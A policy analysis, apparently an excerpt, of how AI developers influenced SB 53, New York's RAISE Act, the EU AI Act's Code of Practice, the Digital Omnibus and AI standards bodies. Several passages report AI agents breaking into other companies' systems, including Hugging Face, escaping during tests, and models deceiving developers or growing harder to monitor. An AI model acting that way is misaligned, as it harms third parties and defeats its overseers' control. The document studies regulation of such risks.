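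New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules, including new reporting requirements, so the state can tighten the law without another vote in the legislature. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

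Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, as Delaney and colleagues observe, so the duty to follow it is less demanding than it sounds. A company must describe its thresholds, but it may set them so high that no model will reach them for years. It may also redact trade secrets and security details from the published version if it explains the redactions in general terms and keeps the full text for five years.

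The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, if either injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and caused $10 million in damage would probably count only if it had also deceived its developer in that way. Developers may therefore not have had to report some of the break-ins of summer 2026.

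Many new models may also be exempt from the release reports. The laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold, but its framework and release reports have to cover only the models above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

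### Amending a promise before breaking it

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to release any model that crosses its cyberattack threshold until outside experts have spent four weeks trying to defeat the safeguards. Its new model then crosses the threshold just as a competitor announces a launch less than two weeks away. Waiting four weeks would cost the developer $50 million.

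If the developer releases the model on March 10 without the tests, it violates its framework. California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would be at most 2% of what the developer gained by not waiting.

It could instead amend the framework on March 9 to read "we will seek outside testing where appropriate," and release the model the next day. SB 53 would then apply as follows:

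- Content: the framework must describe how the company approaches outside assessment. The new sentence describes an approach, if a thin one.
- Notice: the company must publish a material modification and a justification for it within 30 days, which gives it until April 8. The law does not define "material modification," as DLA Piper (2025) notes, and it sets no test for a good justification.
- Release report: on March 10, the company must state how far outside evaluators took part. It may truthfully answer that they did not.
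- Honesty: the company may not claim that the tests took place. If it left the old promise on its website until April, the attorney general could argue that it was misleading the public, so a cautious lawyer would publish the new text on March 9.

The developer has probably obeyed the law and would owe no penalty. But SB 53 does open the change to outside scrutiny. Customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two texts, and the law protects the company's safety staff if they tell the attorney general that the release poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the company's framework requires board approval, the board would also have to approve the change, but it could waive that requirement in the same way.

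New York requires a company to describe its practice in detail. The phrase "where appropriate" might not meet that requirement, and the new office could question the company. An auditor in Illinois would compare the company's conduct with the amended text and might find nothing wrong. Khan raises a similar objection to OpenAI's federal blueprint, under which a developer would write its own framework and decide what to redact, and the audit would check only whether the developer had followed that framework. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, the developer would have had to persuade a regulator on March 9, and the regulator could have refused.

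### Enforcement in 2026

Only California could have enforced its law, SB 53, in 2026, because New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. No public record shows a fine under SB 53 by early December.

The earliest prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model at that risk level and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. According to Fortune, it said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. A court might have to decide whether a company's later explanation of its own ambiguous wording should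 count. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August into an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

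The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an old part of general law that covers conduct harmful to a whole community (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). SB 53 expressly preserves other legal duties and remedies, and its $1 million cap does not limit them. The most serious legal action over frontier safety so far therefore does not depend on OpenAI having broken a promise of its own. SB 53 may still affect cases like this one, because a court can compare what a company did with its published framework.

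### Whether the laws freeze promises or make them vaguer

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. This claim is modest and probably true. A developer will keep a promise if keeping it costs less than either breaking or amending it. Suppose a quiet amendment would cost a company $5 million in lost trust, and an amendment with a published justification would cost $20 million. A law that requires the justification would then protect promises that cost between $5 million and $20 million to keep, as long as breaking them openly would cost even more. It would not protect the $50 million promise in the example.

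The same law gives companies a reason to write less and to keep it vague, since vague promises usually can't lead to a penalty and precise ones can. A lawyer who reviews a new framework will therefore prefer "may" to "will." Neither state rewards a company for promising more, and California only "encourages" disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Existing promises will probably become somewhat harder to remove, and new ones less specific.

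Anthropic's documents offer some support for this. Before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The promise to pause was in the voluntary document, so when Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, it may have had no legal duty to publish its reasons, though it did. A state lawyer could argue otherwise, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. Anthropic could reply that the policy explicitly uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from the statute. There is also an innocent explanation for keeping two documents, which is that a company can set itself ambitious goals more freely if missing one is not illegal.

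The revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI are weaker evidence, because both companies loosened their wording before Newsom signed SB 53. They may have been expecting a law or responding to competition. A better test would score the same frameworks again after a year or two under SB 53 and check whether companies had kept replacing "will" with "may."

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower way for companies to weaken such a law, by helping to define what counts as complying with it. American civil rights law banned employment discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that employers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to comply. Judges gradually came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment. In *When Organizations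 Rule* (2011), Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures without asking whether they worked.

SB 53 gives developers an advantage from the start that employers did not have, because its findings already describe published safety frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers established voluntarily. It also requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices." A judge with no technical training may well ask whether a company did what its competitors do. If the leading companies all qualify their commitments with "where appropriate," a firm promise will look unusual, and a company that made none can show that it followed the consensus.

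## How developers influenced the European Union's AI rules

Like California, the European Union expects developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework and follow it. An EU office can also decide that the framework is not good enough. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California, so developers have more at stake in how the European rules are worded.

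### How the AI Act becomes a company's duties

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt them. The AI Act, which they adopted in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

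The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need a risk assessment in Europe but no release report in California. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law.

Suppose a company's new model is good at hacking. The Act tells the company to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not name a test or an acceptable level of risk. The Code of Practice specifies that cyberattacks are one of the risks, and that the company must define levels of risk, test the model against them and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company still chooses the levels and most of the tests. It can try to influence its duties at every step:

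| Step | Who decides | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Lobby all three, or persuade a national government |
| Code of Practice | Independent chairs write it; the Commission and member states assess it | Comment on drafts, meet the chairs, refuse to sign |
| Guidelines | Commission | Answer the public consultation |
| Safety framework and model reports | The developer | Write them |
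| Enforcement | AI Office | Negotiate, offer remedies, appeal to the EU courts |

The guidelines, published in July 2025, settle questions such as who counts as a provider. For example, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computing power as the original model's training.

### Lobbying over general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023

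The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was classed as high-risk and would have had to meet strict requirements, but a model with thousands of possible uses did not fit the scheme. During 2022, legislators considered applying the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems too.

OpenAI argued against this in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it the following June. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It feared that the wording under discussion would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It also opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work,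 and preferred a requirement to tell people they were dealing with AI.

The final Act largely matches both requests. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and it deals with AI-generated content mainly through labelling. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction. The objection also had some merit, since a provider cannot easily show that a model is accurate enough for an unknown purpose. OpenAI still faced regulation. In June 2023, Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models," which developed into the present rules.

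The AI Act's proposed duties for developers of foundation models nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy objected to them late in the negotiations. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct," with no penalties at first. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded that April, and Aleph Alpha, a German company, both argued that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying models. One of Mistral's founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

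The governments lost the main argument, because the deal reached in December kept binding duties and fines, but they did better on the details. Companies could use codes of practice to show compliance, at least until harmonised standards existed. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably covered no European model at the time, and providers of open models were exempt from some documentation duties unless their models posed systemic risk.

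Mistral had a clear interest in these outcomes and good access to its government. But France and Germany also wanted national champions in AI, and might have taken the same position without lobbying. Some critics later described the start-ups as Trojan horses for American companies, pointing out that Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024. The investment shows that the two companies had interests in common, but Mistral would have preferred lighter rules even without Microsoft's influence.

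### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, most of them academics. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final version on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

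Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Most other participants were limited to large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote on other people's. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, called this privileged access. The Commission said the process was open because anyone who had registered could join a working group and comment on every draft.

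Both descriptions are accurate, and the Act itself favours providers. Article 56 says the AI Office may invite them to help draw up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process." The chairs also needed to hear from the people who would run the tests. But a company that learns in a small meeting which clauses a chair doubts can comment much more effectively on the next draft. Delaney and colleagues describe the resulting code as "written with extensive input from AI companies."

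| | Earlier draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | First draft: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; mass manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the company identifies |
| External evaluation | Third draft: required before release, with an exception for models comparable to ones already shown to be safe | Still required, unless the model is similarly safe or the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator |
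| Publication | First draft: frameworks and risk reports, with sensitive parts removed | Summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The biggest argument was over discrimination, which by the third draft had moved from the compulsory list to a list of risks that companies could consider. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the chairs were narrowing a law that legislators had agreed, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information. There was a legal case for the shorter list, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a simple program can discriminate too. The final Code partly reversed the change by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic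 risks. Automated AI research also remained in another form. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must still assess it as a source of systemic risk.

Industry failed to get external evaluation removed from the Code. The trade association CCIA complained that the third draft still contained burdensome outside assessments, but the chairs kept them. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator could become a loophole, although a company must search for one first. Even so, the Code requires more than the Illinois audits will, because the evaluator tests the model itself.

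The text's rules on publishing documents moved closer to the companies' position. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the change mainly affects researchers, journalists and competitors. But the office gets less information about models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that companies must submit the detailed reports when a model goes on the market, so the high-level framework is the main document covering internal models.

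The chairs presented the third draft as a simpler text that reflected participants' comments. Some of the cuts removed duplication, so the shorter text was not necessarily weaker. Besides companies, the US government also applied pressure, writing to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the Code. The drafts do not identify whose comments persuaded the chairs to make the changes.

### Who signed and who refused

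About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code by the start of August 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Microsoft signed too. Google signed despite saying the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer signed.

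A company that refuses to sign the Code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. Signing is therefore not entirely voluntary. But the threat to refuse still gave developers some bargaining power while the chairs were writing the Code, because a code signed only by small companies would have been of little use. xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter suggests that the chapter was not too demanding for a company with one of the weaker safety frameworks.

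In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, also asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned. However, the Act gave the AI Office no power to fine providers of these models for another year.

### The Digital Omnibus

Industry had more success with the parts of the Act that had not yet taken effect. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposals with technology companies' requests. Legislators agreed on the AI part in May 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, compares that deal with the Commission's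 proposal. With both documents, readers can trace individual requests through the proposal to the deal.

| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA and DigitalEurope: delay high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards or guidance are ready | A delay tied to the readiness of standards | Fixed dates of December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 |
| DigitalEurope and Dot Europe: no public registration of systems that companies have judged not to be high-risk | Registration abolished | Registration kept, with less information required |
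| Google and the trade group ITI: let developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and models | Permission widened | Permission widened, but only where strictly necessary |
| Meta: pause implementation and enforcement of the Act | No general pause | No general pause |

The industry's biggest gain was the delay of 16 months for uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI inside regulated products. But the trade associations wanted more generous terms than fixed dates. If the standards arrived in June 2027, DigitalEurope's formula would postpone the rules to at least June 2028. The rules on hiring will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

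Frontier developers' duties remained in place. A&O Shearman's comparison lists no cut to the obligations on general-purpose models. Developers did get a small concession on AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 of that year to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. The law also gives the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It is convenient for a developer to deal with one regulator for such a product instead of many national ones, but that regulator will also know more about the model.

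The new law weakened one duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and they now only have to "support the development" of that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law, concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is nearly right apart from this change. Legislators also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

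### How much of this was industry influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl make a strong case that the Commission's proposal followed industry lobbying. The companies made specific requests before the proposal appeared, and on registration it gave DigitalEurope and Dot Europe almost exactly what they had asked for. The two groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Liberties, a civil rights organisation, similarly concludes that the package gives large technology companies what they lobbied for.

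The Commission attributed the delay to late standards and to many countries not having set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The recitals of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the same reasons. These reasons explain the delay well, since it would be hard to blame a hospital supplier for missing an unfinished technical standard. But they do not explain the attempt to abolish registration, which did not depend on any standard and which the Commission presented as a way to reduce paperwork.

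The final law matches the industry's requests less closely than the proposal did, because Parliament and the Council restored registration and replaced the open-ended delay. A study of the proposal alone would overstate how much the companies won.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make a broader charge of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched 100 news articles about the Act's final negotiations and three global AI summits, and found 249 instances of 27 patterns that they associate with corporate capture. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The study is useful evidence of how often such arguments appeared in the news, but much weaker evidence that they changed the law, since the count includes arguments that failed, and some people who make such arguments believe them sincerely.

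For frontier models, the drafts and final texts are better evidence of influence than of capture. Developers avoided the high-risk category, and the final Code requires them to address fewer risks and publish less than its first draft did. They did not remove binding duties, external evaluation or fines, and they failed to postpone the rules. Anyone alleging capture would also have to show that the high-risk category, which was designed for products with a known use, would have served the public better.

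### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office could not compel providers to do anything until August 2, 2026. In the year before that, it held technical discussions with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue, with formal powers used when discussion is not enough. Companies can therefore regularly explain why their own approach should count as compliance. Since January 2026, signatories have also met the office in a taskforce.

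The office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026)) and covered security, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

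The office then turned to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October 9 it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, but the office had found them insufficient.

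The European Commission asked for more information in November. Its questions, listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, there was no public record of a fine, a recall or an order to change a model.

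An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Lawyers disagree, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company could argue that it never intended to test in those conditions. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a provider's duty to manage risk would start long before release.

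OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that helps the Commission's case. According to Delaney and colleagues, it defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and requires protection against models copying themselves out of the company. A code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts, but a company would find it awkward to argue in court that a risk it had promised to manage was outside the regulator's authority. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but a cautious lawyer might recommend notifying the EU even if it was doubtful that the Act required it.

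A developer under investigation can still influence the outcome. The Act lets a provider offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This could fix a problem faster than years of litigation. But because the company proposes its own remedy, the AI Office would need enough expertise to recognise a weak one.

That expertise matters because the office often has to rely on what companies report about their models. In an open letter described by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The office can also get information from a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaint tool, and a secure channel through which employees of AI companies can report violations, according to the European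 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

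## Technical standards and the methods used to test models

The AI Office can tell whether a developer has reduced a risk only if someone has decided how to measure that risk. AI laws mostly leave the method to technical documents, which private standards bodies write for many products that use AI. Developers, an industry body, government institutes and nonprofits create the tests for frontier models.

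### How a standard gives a legal word its meaning

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system such as software for ranking job applicants must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its remaining risks must be "acceptable." The provider must also take account of the "state of the art", roughly the best methods that experts generally accept. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 6% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. It would fail a standard that allows a gap of at most two percentage points, but pass one that only requires the provider to measure the gap, record it and have a manager approve it.

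Standards bodies tend to write the second kind of rule. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of the committee responsible for the AI Act's standards, acknowledged that such rules can make it harder to enforce an outcome.

A European standard acquires legal effect in four steps, which the European Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman:

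1. The Commission asks a European standards body for a standard on particular articles of a law.
2. The body drafts and adopts it.
3. The Commission checks whether the text covers the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the articles the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then prove compliance another way, so most will probably follow it. The EU's Court of Justice treats such standards as part of EU law. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference to it.

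The current standards work covers high-risk systems, so it affects frontier developers mainly when their models are used in them. But the AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and these could eventually replace the Code of Practice.

### Who may join, and what it costs

In 2021, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. To take part, a company joins a national body, pays a fee and asks to send an expert. The experts draft standards in working groups. National delegations then agree their positions at home and vote on the drafts. The global bodies ISO and IEC have a similar committee, SC 42. An ISO draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are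 negative.

Before a vote, the experts try to reach consensus, which in standards work means the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest. Attending every meeting makes it easier to sustain an objection, because someone who misses two may find that the group has settled the point.

Large companies can attend more meetings, and they can do so in more countries because they may join the national body wherever they have a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager. This is a single anonymous account, but a former consumer representative described the same practice. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

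Time is the largest burden for a small organisation. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that following the work and consolidating comments was a full-time job. An expert from another nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and even reading a draft can cost money. DIN (2026) sells the German draft of the first AI Act standard from €149.80.

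The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups. The European Commission reports average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer group and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, which must cover all their work on standards. The organisations can comment but not vote. They would need roughly twice the resources to follow SC 42, the international AI standards committee, as well. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and that at most five wrote the standards.

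In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked who wins when private bodies write international rules. Drawing on surveys of American and European companies, they argued that wealth and technical strength are not enough, and that companies do better if they hear about a proposal early and are represented through a national system that fits the international one. Germany has one leading standards body, which matches the structure of ISO and IEC, where each country has one member. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, so its companies often learned of proposals late and took several different positions.

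JTC 21's drafting process supports the point about timing. Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak, a former participant, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. Being American is less of a disadvantage here than the theory predicts, because a company with offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin can join three European national bodies and use their systems as its own. A small company can't do this, whether American or German.

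### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to take part or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 people, including a few from other online sources.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
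| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft, four at IBM, two at Amazon and at least one at Google. The study names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

By contrast, the European Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the committee's own survey, launched in March 2025.

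Both counts have weaknesses. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the LinkedIn search missed many. People who advertise their committee work may also differ from those who do not. The questionnaire relied on people to describe themselves. The results depend heavily on how one classifies consultants, who need not disclose their clients. If the 24 consultants in the first count had called themselves independents, the share outside industry would have risen from 45% to 62%.

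Head counts also don't show who edits the standards or leads the working groups. At the time of the study, a Microsoft employee edited the standard on quality management, but the organisation for small businesses led the working group responsible for it, and ETUC led a group on inclusiveness. Large companies have more people and experience, but they do not control every important post.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that rules against conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also said it did not hold the affiliations,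 and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards.

The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on November 25 without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission to seek more openness from the standards bodies (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

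### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. As of early December 2026, only one standard appears to have legal effect. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to control how it builds and maintains a system. CEN and CENELEC published it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reports that it took effect on October 14 after the Commission published the reference. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for public comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027.

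A dispute over an international standard held up the work on quality management by more than a year. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which a Microsoft employee edited. According to an expert active on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it. But the ISO standard deals mainly with risks to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO standard, a company could have weighed harm to an applicant against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to see what it could keep.

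Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examines similar delays at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members write many of the technical standards the internet runs on. The group became much slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the group published only for information, on which companies had less at stake, and linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would benefit from them.

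JTC 21 partly fits this account, since companies that already followed the ISO standard would have gained if Europe had adopted it. But the committee's task was also unusually hard, because harmonised standards had previously dealt with product safety, not fundamental rights, and the Act itself was still changing until 2024.

Whether companies lose or gain from delay depends on the law. If a duty starts on a fixed date, a late standard leaves them without an easy way to comply. If the duty starts only when the standard is ready, a six-month dispute saves €6 million for a company that would spend €1 million a month on compliance. The Digital Omnibus proposal would have given companies an incentive to delay by tying the high-risk rules to the readiness of standards. Legislators removed most of that incentive by setting fixed dates, but companies might still hope for another postponement because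 late standards helped to justify this one. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of delaying on purpose but offered no proof.

Smaller companies have more reason to want the standards soon. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) argue that companies need at least 12 months to implement them and warn that the annual cost could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI industry association, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in how the EU solves it.

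In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let small groups of already active experts finish late drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passed its public enquiry could also skip the final vote, and the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A trade union could therefore point out a real flaw on time and still see the standard published uncorrected, unless the Commission refused to cite it. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought the measures weakened the principle of consensus, while supporters thought they balanced urgency with transparency.

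### Choosing a friendly forum

The push for the ISO standard resembles what the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole described in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the owner of a technology chooses which body will certify it. A friendlier body asks for fewer changes, but its approval persuades fewer users. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body that users will still believe, and that body has to be tougher when the technology looks weaker.

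Suppose a regulator accepts a safety test only if it thinks the test is at least 80% likely to be sound. It puts that likelihood at 50% on the developer's word alone, 70% if an industry body endorses the test and 90% if an independent institute does, so the developer needs the institute's endorsement. If published evidence then raises the first two figures to 65% and 85%, the industry body's endorsement is enough.

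The model fits the ISO episode fairly well. SC 42 was the more favorable forum, but the Commission decided which standards would count and did not accept SC 42's work for this purpose. Frontier developers in California have more choice. SB 53 requires them to describe how they use national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but doesn't require them to choose the strictest. A legislature can limit forum shopping by naming the body whose methods count, although companies then have more reason to influence that body.

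### Who sets the methods for frontier models

There are few formal standards for testing whether a model could help with a biological attack or escape its developer's control. Four organisations outside the individual companies do much of the work on testing methods.

| Organisation | Who runs it | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023; Amazon and Meta joined later | Publishes shared practices for safety frameworks and tests |
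| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Writes voluntary guidance and tests models |
| AI Security Institute | British government | Builds tests, tests models and publishes free testing software |
| METR | Independent nonprofit | Measures how well models work on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments |

The Forum lets developers compare methods and share information about threats, which can keep them from repeating each other's mistakes. Its members also have a common interest in tests they can all pass. If its reports become the evidence of "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53, regulated companies will have written part of the standard they are judged by.

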